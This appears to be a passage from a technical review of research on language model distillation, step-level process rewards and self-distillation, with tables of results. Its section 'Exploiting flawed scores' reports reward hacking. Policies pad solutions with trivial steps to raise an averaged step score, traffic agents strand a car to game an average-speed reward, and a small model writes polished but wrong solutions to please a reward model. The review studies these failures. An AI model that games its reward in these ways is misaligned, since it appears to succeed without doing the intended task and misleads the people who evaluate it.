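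The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a large teacher trained briefly and a small one trained for longer are interchangeable if their losses are equal. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues regard this as a special case that holds when every teacher has trained for the number of tokens that suits its size. In a small synthetic task, they also kept the teacher's size fixed and gave it more training data, and found that the student got worse past a certain point.

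The same effect can provably occur in a simple regression problem. Suppose the target is the sum of four independent functions, each with weight 1, and any model's squared weights may add up to at most 1. A teacher that can use only the first function gives it a weight of 1. A teacher that can use all four gives each a weight of ½, which brings it closer to the target. But a student that can use only the first function copies a weight of 1 from the first teacher and ½ from the second, so the better teacher produces the worse student. The limit on total weight made the second teacher put less weight on the first function in order to include three that its student could not represent.

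Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data, ordinary training catches up with distillation from even a well-chosen teacher, though larger students need more computation to reach that point. If a developer must train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is the better use of the same total computation. Their scaling law may not apply to students that learn from texts written by a teacher, as in the experiments of Li, Yue and colleagues. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to carry over but did not test this.

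### Size or competence

Li, Yue and colleagues trained ten student models, and every model with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short rationales, while every model with at least 7 billion did better with long ones. Competence, measured by the score after training on short rationales, predicts which length worked better almost as well as size does. The only exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 31.5% and did better with long rationales, although three higher-scoring students did better with short ones. That score may understate its competence, because Llama-3.2-3B scored higher after the same training. Larger models are usually more competent, so ten models from two families aren't enough to tell whether size or competence explains the results.

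Comparisons between models of the same size favor competence over parameter count as the explanation for the learnability gap. Training in mathematics reduced the gap for a 1.5B model, and instruction tuning generally reduced it too. For teachers, Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's loss predicts its effect on the student, and that also knowing its size does not improve the prediction.

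A general test score is still an imperfect measure of the competence that matters. Before training, Gemma-3-1B solved 24% of Luo and colleagues' problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 14%, yet Gemma lost nine points after training on 220,000 long rationales and Qwen lost three. A student probably needs to be able to carry out and check the kind of reasoning it is learning to write, and a score for short answers measures that ability only indirectly. Reinforcement learning gave the 0.5B Qwen model some of that ability, raising its score from below its baseline to above it without adding parameters. Competence therefore explains these results better than size does, although size is a convenient first guess when nothing else is known about a model.

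## Experiments with step-by-step rewards

Step rewards have raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others, even among models of similar size. They have helped most when the scores came from outside the policy, for example from reference solutions or another model's success rate. When the policy had to produce the scores itself through extra sampling, using the same computation for ordinary training on final answers helped more.

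### Similar answers, better reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. Besides counting wrong final answers, they measured *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step. In one such problem, the model had to find how many face masks a man uses every two days. It calculated that he uses 6 a day, then multiplied by 2 because "there are 2 days in a day", which gave the right answer.

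For each test problem the model wrote 96 solutions and then chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | How the model chose | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
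| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then training on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers and training on human solutions produced similar numbers of wrong answers, even though final answers supplied at most four tokens of labels per question and human solutions supplied hundreds. Imitating human solutions led to fewer reasoning errors, but the size of that advantage is uncertain because raters often disagreed. Trace error ranges from 8% to 32% in the first row and from 5% to 18% in the second, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find a mistake.

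The last two rows compare the reward models most directly, and the process labels made almost no difference there. The outcome reward model seems to have learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The two reward models were not independent, because the process model started from the outcome model's weights.

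### Choosing solutions with a reward model

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a much clearer advantage for process supervision. The study used a more capable model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and far more feedback, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For each test problem, a reward model scored many sampled solutions and the highest-scoring one was selected. With the process reward model, the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

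The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times larger than the process reward model's, which consisted mostly of wrong solutions that looked convincing. To control for these differences, Lightman and colleagues compared smaller reward models that were trained on the same solutions and differed only in their labels. The large process reward model provided the labels in place of humans. The models trained on step labels chose better solutions at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

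Part of the advantage of step labels came from mistakes in the outcome labels, since checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. When the large model judged whole solutions instead, the models trained on outcome labels improved but still did worse than those trained on step labels.

In all these tests, Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward models and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. Their result is about selection, which limits the effect of a reward model's errors because choosing the best of $N$ samples can make any particular solution at most $N$ times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can keep raising the probability of solutions that the original model would almost never write. A reward model may therefore be accurate enough to choose among samples but too inaccurate to use for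 reinforcement learning.

### Whose progress to reward

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often score a step by how often attempts that start from it succeed. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, asked which model should make these attempts. They call that model the *prover* and define the progress of a step as the change in the prover's chance of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

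Here $Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$ is the probability that prover $\mu$ reaches the right answer after the policy has taken step $a_h$. Training adds a multiple of this progress to the usual reward for the final answer. Rewarding the change in the prover's success rate avoids the problem that the theorems on shaping identify with rewarding the rate itself. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's success rate directly, the policies learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve it afterwards.

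The policy is a poor prover for itself. Training on final answers already favors steps that raise the policy's own chance of success, so on average its own progress adds no new direction to the update. Progress is also close to zero when the prover is very weak or very strong, because it then fails or succeeds whichever step it starts from, and its chance of success barely changes between steps.

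How strong the prover should be depends on the policy's competence. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy make $K$ attempts and count a success if any is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows the difference between such provers' success rates after a better step and after a worse one, in percentage points.

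| Policy's success after the worse and better step | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 | 28 | 0.1 |

The weak policy in the first row gets a useful signal only from the strongest of the three provers. For the policy in the second row, the same prover succeeds almost every time after either step, so its success rate doesn't distinguish the two steps.

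The prover must distinguish between steps, and the steps it rates as good must roughly match those that are good for the policy. A step might be good only for the prover because it sets up a method that the policy can't finish. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement from one idealized update. The bound rises with how much progress varies across the steps the policy might take, and falls if the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts with the policy's.

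Experiments on MATH tested this with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Some used beam search, which extends several partial solutions at a time and keeps the most promising. A prover with 4 attempts worked better than one with 2 or 32. When the provers were other models, the 2B policy did best with the 9B prover and the 9B policy with the 27B prover. The 27B policy did better with the 9B prover than with the 27B prover, which was the policy itself. The theory already counts a policy as a poor prover for itself, so this result is not clear evidence that a weak teacher can beat a strong one.

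Search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, the 2B and 9B policies ended up about 7% more accurate than policies trained on outcome rewards, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the iterations. The 2B prover worked best for both policies, although they soon outperformed it. The iteration count excludes the attempts needed to train the model that predicts progress, so the reduction in total computation must be smaller.

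### Step rewards from reference solutions

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found that a very small model gained more from step rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and varied only the reward. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. They also tried mixtures of the step reward and the outcome reward.

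| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The untrained model scored 33.1%, but it answered without writing any steps, so some of the improvement over that score may come just from writing out a solution. The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of the 1,319 test questions. It could still vary between training runs, and Palandye and colleagues report only one accuracy for each reward. They attribute the dip at 10% to a conflict between the two signals, but it could also be variation between runs.

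The process reward also used more information than the outcome reward. It rewarded the model for reproducing the steps of a known solution, which makes it partly imitation. Because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, it usually rewarded correct answers too. Training a third model only to imitate the reference solutions would show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from seeing the steps.

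The more accurate model produced fewer logically sound solutions. On a sample of 45 questions, it produced 10, compared with 18 for the model trained on outcomes and 27 for the one with 90% process reward. Its solutions also differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 for the outcome-trained model. Uesato and colleagues found the opposite, and the difference in rewards probably explains why. Here, matching a calculation earns credit even if the steps around it contradict each other, whereas the human labelers in the earlier study judged whether each step made sense.

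### What a step score costs

Many comparisons give each method the same number of updates, which ignores the compute needed to produce the rewards. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, corrected for this in 1,668 training runs on six small models. To compute their main dense reward, the Monte Carlo reward, they cut each solution at five places and sampled four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success at that point. Each segment's reward is the change in this estimate from its start to its end.

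One update uses 64 solutions, for which the Monte Carlo reward needs 1,280 continuations that the method scores and then discards. These continuations make up 91% of the tokens generated in training. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates at about 21,000 tokens each, while GRPO with the Monte Carlo reward made 50 at about 245,000 tokens each.

On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with the Monte Carlo reward scored 1.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower with the same number of tokens and 7.8 points lower with the same training time. The gap was smaller at equal time because continuations add proportionally less time than tokens, since a computer can generate them in large batches and doesn't train on them. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and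 2.2 points at equal time.

A step reward can therefore be more useful per example and still not justify the extra tokens. By one estimate that Singh and colleagues made from the gradients, an update with the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as an ordinary one. It used almost twelve times as many tokens. The information in the step scores came entirely from checking final answers, and the same number of tokens could be used for many more checks on new problems.

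The learner's size made little difference to this result. At equal tokens, the Monte Carlo reward was 8.0 points behind on a 0.6B model, 9.1 on a 1.7B model and 10.0 on a 4B model, with three runs for each. Nothing here suggests that larger models benefit more from the signal, at least up to 4B.

Singh and colleagues also tried replacing the continuations with a method that takes less compute, a simple regression that predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal features. With the same number of tokens, one version finished 0.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO and another finished 0.4 points behind. Fitting the regression made training about a quarter slower, and with the same training time both versions finished behind ordinary GRPO, by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

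They had more success with choosing problems. Before each update, they predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those with predictions closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, this put the 0.6B Qwen3 model 1.7 points ahead of ordinary GRPO and the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model 0.8 points ahead. The method generally helped when the policy was likely to fail on most candidates, so that selection shifted training toward easier problems. Matching problems to the learner's competence was a better use of computation than scoring its steps. The gain was modest, though, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of this method.

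These results have limits. The policy served as its own prover, which Setlur and colleagues had argued against, so the main benefit of the Monte Carlo reward could only be a less noisy update. The budgets were also small enough that ordinary GRPO was still improving quickly, which makes extra updates especially valuable. In a longer comparison, with solutions of up to 768 tokens and equal training time, the reward was only 3.3 points behind with four continuations per cut and 1.1 behind with one. VinePPO, an earlier method that also samples continuations, reached a standard algorithm's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, using nine continuations per step and models already fine-tuned on the task.

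### Selecting with step scores or training on them

A process reward model that is good at choosing solutions can fail as a training signal. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026) trained a standard process reward model on a fifth of Lightman and colleagues' step labels. Using it to choose among solutions sampled from six language models raised their average accuracy on MATH problems from 64.4% to 69.1%.

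They then used the process reward model's scores in reinforcement learning, but only on questions where every sampled answer was wrong and GRPO alone would learn nothing. They still used the final-answer reward for all other questions. The policy initially averaged 59.2% on six mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 63.0%, while GRPO with the process reward model ended at 59.0%.

The fall below the starting point is too small to mean much. It comes from AIME, a set of competition problems on which accuracy dropped from 23.3% to 16.7%, while the average of the other five benchmarks rose by about one point. The four-point loss compared with ordinary GRPO is harder to dismiss. A likely reason is that every solution in these training groups had failed, so the model could only rank failures against each other, whereas selection usually starts from a pool that includes correct solutions.

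Gan and colleagues got better results with a different process reward model. A standard one scores each point in a solution separately. Theirs tracks the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$:

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - b_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,r_t$$

where $b_t$ is the probability that the step breaks valid reasoning and $r_t$ the probability that it repairs an earlier mistake. This links every step to the final answer, so the model can learn from outcome labels as well as step labels. It raised the policy's accuracy to 65.4%, or 63.2% when the researchers set the repair probability to zero. Trained on step labels alone, it gave only 59.8%. The damage in the first experiment thus came from poor scores, not from step rewards as such.

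Whether to use a reward model to select answers or to train the policy may also depend on the policy. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared these two uses of one process reward model on medical multiple-choice questions. The 8-billion-parameter model scores each step of a diagnosis or argument. In one arm, it chose the best of 16 answers from an unchanged policy. In the other, they trained the policy on the scores with GRPO, then took a majority vote among 16 samples without using the reward model. Training used the test questions but not their answers.

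| Policy | Use of step scores | MedQA, five options | MedMCQA | DDXPlus | MedQA, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Training | 72.5% | 62.1% | 85.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Selection | 68.0% | 57.0% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training | 49.3% | 55.3% | 87.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Selection | 57.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 59.0% |

Training was better on all four datasets at 4B, while selection was better on three of the four at 1.7B. Fan and colleagues attribute this difference to the policy's capacity. Selection needs only one good answer in 16 attempts, but training needs a policy that can learn to produce good answers regularly.

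Another explanation is that selection keeps an 8B model involved at test time, which helps more when the policy is smaller. A 1.7B policy could learn everything it can from the step scores and still do worse than a 1.7B policy with an 8B judge. The small policy did learn from the scores, averaging 61.4% after training on them and 56.1% after training to agree with its own majority answers. Repeating the comparison with a 1.7B reward model would help separate the two explanations.

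### Exploiting flawed scores

Fan and colleagues defined the reward for a solution as its lowest step score, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. When they used the average instead, the reward rose almost to its maximum of 1, but accuracy fell 0.9 points below that of the untrained policy. A policy can raise the average by adding easy steps, without correcting a bad one. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for an average of 0.67. Adding six trivial steps that score 0.95 raises the average to 0.86 but leaves the lowest score at 0.2.

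A more competent learner may find flaws in its reward more easily. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this idea with small agents that controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin or played a video game. They designed nine flawed rewards and trained policy networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks earned more of the flawed reward, but for five of the nine rewards they did worse on the measure the designers cared about. In four of those five cases, the decline was abrupt.

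In one traffic task, the goal was to shorten the average journey, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. The stopped car never finished its journey. A flawed reward can cause such failures even when it is positively correlated with the true one, as it was in most of the environments that Pan and colleagues tested.

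The other four flawed rewards caused no such harm as networks grew. In the video game, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew better, which also increased their score. These experiments did not use language models or grade steps of reasoning.

Language models have shown the reverse pattern in at least one case. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) used the product of a process reward model's step scores as the entire reward, without checking answers. A 1.5B policy trained this way solved 31.2% of GSM8K, compared with 71.1% after ordinary GRPO. It wrote orderly solutions that earned high scores despite basic errors. A 7B policy did almost as well as it did after ordinary GRPO, scoring 92.0% compared with 92.3%.

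These results can be reconciled if a policy learns whichever behavior raises its reward most easily. The 7B policy could already solve most of the problems, so it could easily score well with correct solutions. For the 1.5B policy, it may have been easier to copy the style that the reward model scored highly. In the traffic task, stopping the car earned more reward than any intended solution, and only the larger networks found it. More competence should then reduce exploitation when correct work earns the highest reward, and increase it when the behavior with the highest reward is a trick that takes skill to discover. This is a hypothesis, and two policies are weak evidence for it, especially if their training settings also differed.

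Checking answers protects a weak policy from most of this damage. When Agrawal and colleagues used the product of step scores only on questions where every attempt had failed, the 1.5B policy recovered to 71.0% on GSM8K. Gan and colleagues borrowed this rule for their experiment. The complete VeriGate method also gives different steps different credit. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points at 1.5B and 1.6 points at 7B. Almost all of the difference between these gains comes from one benchmark, AMC, and without it both are about one point. On MATH problems at 1.5B, a GRPO variant without step scores reached 44.4%, compared with 41.6% for VeriGate.

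Even sound step scores can do harm when weighted too heavily. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the Monte Carlo reward five times the weight of the outcome reward. The policy's accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training, although the reward's gradient still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the correct gradient. The policy's outputs became much more random and moved far from those of the original model. With a weight of 1 or less, the reward made no appreciable difference compared with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates.

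### Why the results differ

The experiments that train a policy disagree partly because they held different things equal.

| Study | Source of the step scores | Equal in both arms | Different besides the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | Another model's success rate | Starting policy | Work to train a progress predictor |
| Palandye and colleagues | Reference solutions | Policy, updates and attempts | Access to the reference steps |
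| Singh and colleagues | The policy's own success rate | Tokens or training time | Number of updates |
| Gan and colleagues | A model trained on human labels | Policy, data and training budget | Work to train the reward model |
| Fan and colleagues | An 8B medical reward model | Samples per test question | Training in one arm, an 8B judge at test time in the other |

Model size can't explain the disagreement. Palandye and colleagues' 0.5B policy gained ten points from step rewards, while Singh and colleagues' 0.6B policy lost eight. The first policy's scores were based on solutions that people had already written, so they took almost no compute and drew on steps the policy might not have found itself. The second policy had to use its own attempts to produce every score, and the scores taught it nothing it couldn't eventually have learned from final answers. The results would have been much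 closer if the comparison had counted the work of writing the reference solutions, or had not counted the second policy's continuations.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the case where theory predicts the largest benefit, a policy that is good at single steps but almost never completes a solution. Most of these policies could already solve a substantial share of their training problems. Agrawal and colleagues come closest, since their 1.5B policy started with no correct attempts on 46% of the MATH training problems, and step scores applied only where every attempt had failed. Their gains were far from exponential, but the theorems assume perfect checks, and their scores came from a learned model that is often wrong on hard problems. *DAPO-MATH*, a harder set on which the same policy initially failed 83% of the problems, seems a better place to look for a large effect. However,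 Agrawal and colleagues found that the reward model's scores matched correctness least well on that set, so reliable scores are hardest to get for the problems that most need step rewards.

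## Experiments in which a model teaches itself from privileged context

Self-distillation helped larger language models more than smaller ones when the models learned from test results on their own programs. In one study where models learned from reference solutions to mathematics problems, however, the gains shrank as models grew. Much of the gain in mathematics also appears when the reference solves a different problem, or when there is no reference at all.

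### From feedback to credit for each token

In self-distillation, a model first acts as the student and writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$. The same model then acts as the teacher and processes $y$ again, but is also given privileged context $c$, such as an error message or a worked solution. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in $y$ without generating new text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

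Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO, for self-distillation policy optimization. It minimizes

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\|\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities count as fixed targets, so training can't lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the context. Minimizing this loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each possible next token $v$ at position $t$ gets the credit

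$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. Qwen3-8B writes `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The plus sign then gets a credit of ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2. If the probability of a closing parenthesis at that point rises from 0.08 to 0.8, the parenthesis gets a credit of +2.3, even though the model didn't write it there. A token such as `return` is about equally likely with and without the feedback, so its credit is close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same credit.

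This method provides a dense signal with little computation, because rereading an answer takes much less time than writing one. By contrast, the step rewards that Singh and colleagues tested required many extra continuations. The method also needs no separately trained reward model. But how accurately it assigns credit is limited by how well the model understands the context.

### Learning from test results

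The main test of SDPO used 131 competitive programming questions from LiveCodeBench. During training, each program ran on a random half of its question's tests. If any attempt in the same group of samples was correct, the teacher saw a correct attempt. Otherwise it saw the error message or failed test from the student's attempt. On the full set of tests, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Training and evaluation used the same questions, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on new questions. On science and tool-use tasks with separate test questions, where the only context was a correct attempt by the model itself, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%.

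SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, from slight for the smallest Qwen3 models to much larger at 8B. In the older Qwen2.5 family, SDPO beat GRPO with the 7B model but did worse with the 1.5B model. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, since larger models are better at using information in the prompt. A weak model that misreads an error message will give credit to the wrong tokens. Consistent with this, adding GRPO's credit to SDPO's helped considerably at 0.6B but slightly hurt larger models.

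SDPO differs from GRPO in both the information it uses and how finely it assigns credit. To separate the two effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's credits over each answer and gave every token the average. This version assigns credit as coarsely as GRPO but still uses the feedback. It beat GRPO, so the information helps by itself. Assigning separate credit to the most likely token at each position worked better, and doing so for the 100 most likely tokens worked best. Part of the coarse version's advantage may come from questions on which every attempt fails, where GRPO learns nothing.

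The two kinds of feedback also complemented each other. After 60 updates, the student reached 39.9% accuracy when the teacher was given only test output, 42.6% when it was given only a correct attempt, and 48.3% when it was given both. Before training, the teacher solved 42.4% of the questions with only correct attempts and 42.5% with both, so its accuracy didn't predict which context would help the student more.

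Failed attempts still produce error messages, so SDPO can learn before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, training on one question at a time. At the start, the teacher solved none of them, even when it could see the feedback. SDPO needed an average of 1,739 attempts to find a correct program, compared with 2,180 for repeated sampling from the unchanged model, with each unsuccessful run counted as 2,750 attempts. It was faster on five questions and slower on four. Theory predicts an exponential benefit from feedback on steps in this situation, but the theorems assume a perfect check of every token, and an error message is far less precise.

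### Reference solutions at three sizes

Self-distillation can also use the worked solutions that come with many mathematics datasets. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher such solutions and trained three Qwen3 models. These models can write a long rationale before answering, in what is called thinking mode, or answer more directly with thinking off. During training, the student wrote attempts of at most 1,024 tokens with thinking off, and the teacher reread them in thinking mode. The models were also tested in thinking mode.

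Their loss reverses the arguments of SDPO's KL divergence and adds an upper limit on each vocabulary entry's contribution. Without the limit, stylistic words dominated training because the teacher and student differed more on them than on numbers and operators. The teacher stays frozen as the original model, while SDPO's teacher slowly follows the student.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) repeated the method at the same sizes in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. The table shows the average percentage-point gain over the untrained model on three mathematics competitions.

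| Experiment | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, after 100 updates | 5.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, best checkpoints | 6.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |

The smallest model gained the most in both studies, but only in the second did gains shrink steadily as models got larger. Each competition has 30 problems, so consistently solving one more problem in one competition would raise the average by 1.1 points. Hossain and colleagues also report scores for the method with a larger training budget, which are 3.7 points above their untrained 4B model and 2.2 above their untrained 8B model. The near-zero gain at 8B with the smaller budget therefore comes partly from the training setup.

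Hossain and colleagues tested what the reference contributes by cutting off the student's attempts at points between 10% and 90% of their length and letting the model continue, with or without seeing the reference. The table shows how often the model then reached the correct answer.

| Attempt being continued | Model | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1.7B | 77% | 37% |
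| Failed | 4B | 67% | 50% |
| Correct | 1.7B | 99% | 95% |
| Correct | 4B | 99% | 97% |

The teacher had a large advantage only on failed attempts, and that advantage was smaller for the 4B model. An unrelated or empty reference gave no advantage, so the content of the solution mattered in this test. But about 70% of the attempts used in training did not reach a correct answer, mostly because they ran out of tokens. Most of the training signal therefore came from places where the teacher relied heavily on information the student didn't have.

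### The imitation gap

A student can't fully copy a teacher whose choices depend on hidden information. Let $Z$ be what the student sees at some position, $R$ the reference and $A$ the teacher's next token. With Zhao and colleagues' loss, and ignoring its upper limit, the best the student can do is match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the references that are possible given $Z$. Hossain and colleagues show that the loss that remains is the conditional mutual information

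$$I(A; R \mid Z=z) = H(A \mid Z=z) - H(A \mid R, Z=z)$$

which is the number of bits that the reference adds about the teacher's next token, beyond what the student can see. This remaining loss is the *imitation gap*.

Suppose the next step of a solution is to substitute either a sine or a cosine, and the student's information leaves the two equally likely. The teacher sees the reference and gives 90% to the right one. Averaged over the two possible references, the teacher gives 50% to each, so the student learns to do the same. The student's uncertainty is 1 bit, the teacher's is 0.47 bits, and the difference of 0.53 bits is a loss that further training can't remove. With the arguments of the KL divergence in SDPO's order, the best student is the same, but the remaining loss is 0.74 bits. If the teacher instead gave 90% to sine whichever reference it saw, the student could copy it exactly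 and the loss would be zero.

Every problem in the training set has one fixed reference, so a sufficiently competent student could infer the information in it without seeing it. The gap between student and teacher therefore depends on the student's competence. In the recovery test, the 4B model closed more of this gap on its own than the 1.7B model did.

A smaller gap should make the teacher easier to copy, so the gap alone doesn't explain why gains shrink in larger models. A larger model also has less to learn from the reference. Hossain and colleagues think both matter, because training continues to concentrate on failed attempts even as the reference becomes less useful. They ran the recovery test only at 1.7B and 4B, so it provides no direct evidence about the 8B model, where the gain almost disappeared.

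Their remedy is to train on successful attempts. For each problem the model writes eight attempts, and training uses the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher's context is another attempt at the same problem, usually a failed one, so the method needs no written solutions. It improved on the untrained models by 3.6 points at 1.7B parameters, 3.8 at 4B and 3.2 at 8B. GRPO, which checked the same final answers, gained at most 0.6 points.

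The stable gains required much more computation. At 1.7B, the remedy generated 43.5 million tokens, compared with 2.8 million for the original method. Its advantage over the original method with the larger training budget was only 0.1 points at 4B and 1.0 at 8B. Since the remedy's teacher usually has a failed attempt in its context, the student must be learning something other than the contents of a correct solution.

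### Sixteen kinds of context

Context can be much richer than a single worked solution when a model acts in an environment over many steps. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 kinds of context on three such tasks. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, AppWorld requires writing code to operate simulated apps, and τ²-retail is a customer-service task. Some contexts recorded a stronger model's successful attempt in varying detail, and others were hints written from such an attempt. The table shows success rates for four conditions, using attempts and summaries by GLM-5.2.

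| Student | Context in training | ALFWorld | AppWorld | τ²-retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B instruction model | Untrained | 10.4% | 7.8% | 36.7% |
| | Short summary | 68.2% | 14.9% | 44.0% |
| | Actions | 71.7% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| | Actions, observations and reasoning | 87.9% | 29.9% | 49.1% |
| 30B instruction model | Untrained | 27.8% | 26.0% | 47.9% |
| | Short summary | 77.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% |
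| | Actions | 76.2% | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| | Actions, observations and reasoning | 88.0% | 52.2% | 58.4% |
| 4B thinking model | Untrained | 47.0% | 4.7% | 62.6% |
| | Short summary | 80.1% | 5.9% | 62.4% |
| | Actions | 78.8% | 9.8% | 61.9% |
| | Actions, observations and reasoning | 91.0% | 11.9% | 51.5% |

For both instruction models, the full record was better than the actions alone on every task. The gain did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was larger for the 4B model on ALFWorld and τ²-retail, and larger for the 30B model on AppWorld.

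The thinking model also improved greatly on ALFWorld. On τ²-retail, however, its success rate fell from 62.6% to 51.5% with the full record, and to 46.9% with actions and observations. Before training, it had already solved 88.9% of the τ²-retail tasks at least once in four attempts. Zou and colleagues suggest that a detailed record interfered with a strategy that already worked. A shorter hint describing mistakes and reusable strategies raised the model's success rate to 66.1%.

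The choice of which model wrote the context mattered more for summaries than for full records. On ALFWorld, the 4B instruction model scored 68.2% after training with GLM-5.2's summaries and 32.2% with those of another strong model, Qwen3.7-Plus. With full records from the same two models, its scores differed by less than two points. Writing a summary means deciding what to leave out, and a poor choice can remove the part the student needs.

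Context that makes the teacher successful can fail to teach the student anything. In a modified version of ALFWorld, completing a task revealed a passcode, and the score depended only on submitting it. A model with the passcode in its prompt succeeded 98.1% of the time, but self-distillation with that context did not improve the student, because it can't learn to produce a code that it never sees and that changes with every task. When the context also included the record of the task, the student learned about equally well whether the passcode at the end was right or wrong.

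Zou and colleagues therefore looked for a way to judge context without training on it. Their best measure is how much more the context lowers the probability of the student's tokens at steps that a separate model identified as mistakes than at comparable steps in other attempts. It correlated positively with training results in all nine combinations of student and task, though the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.94. The teacher's success rate with the context was a much less reliable measure, as the passcode test would suggest.

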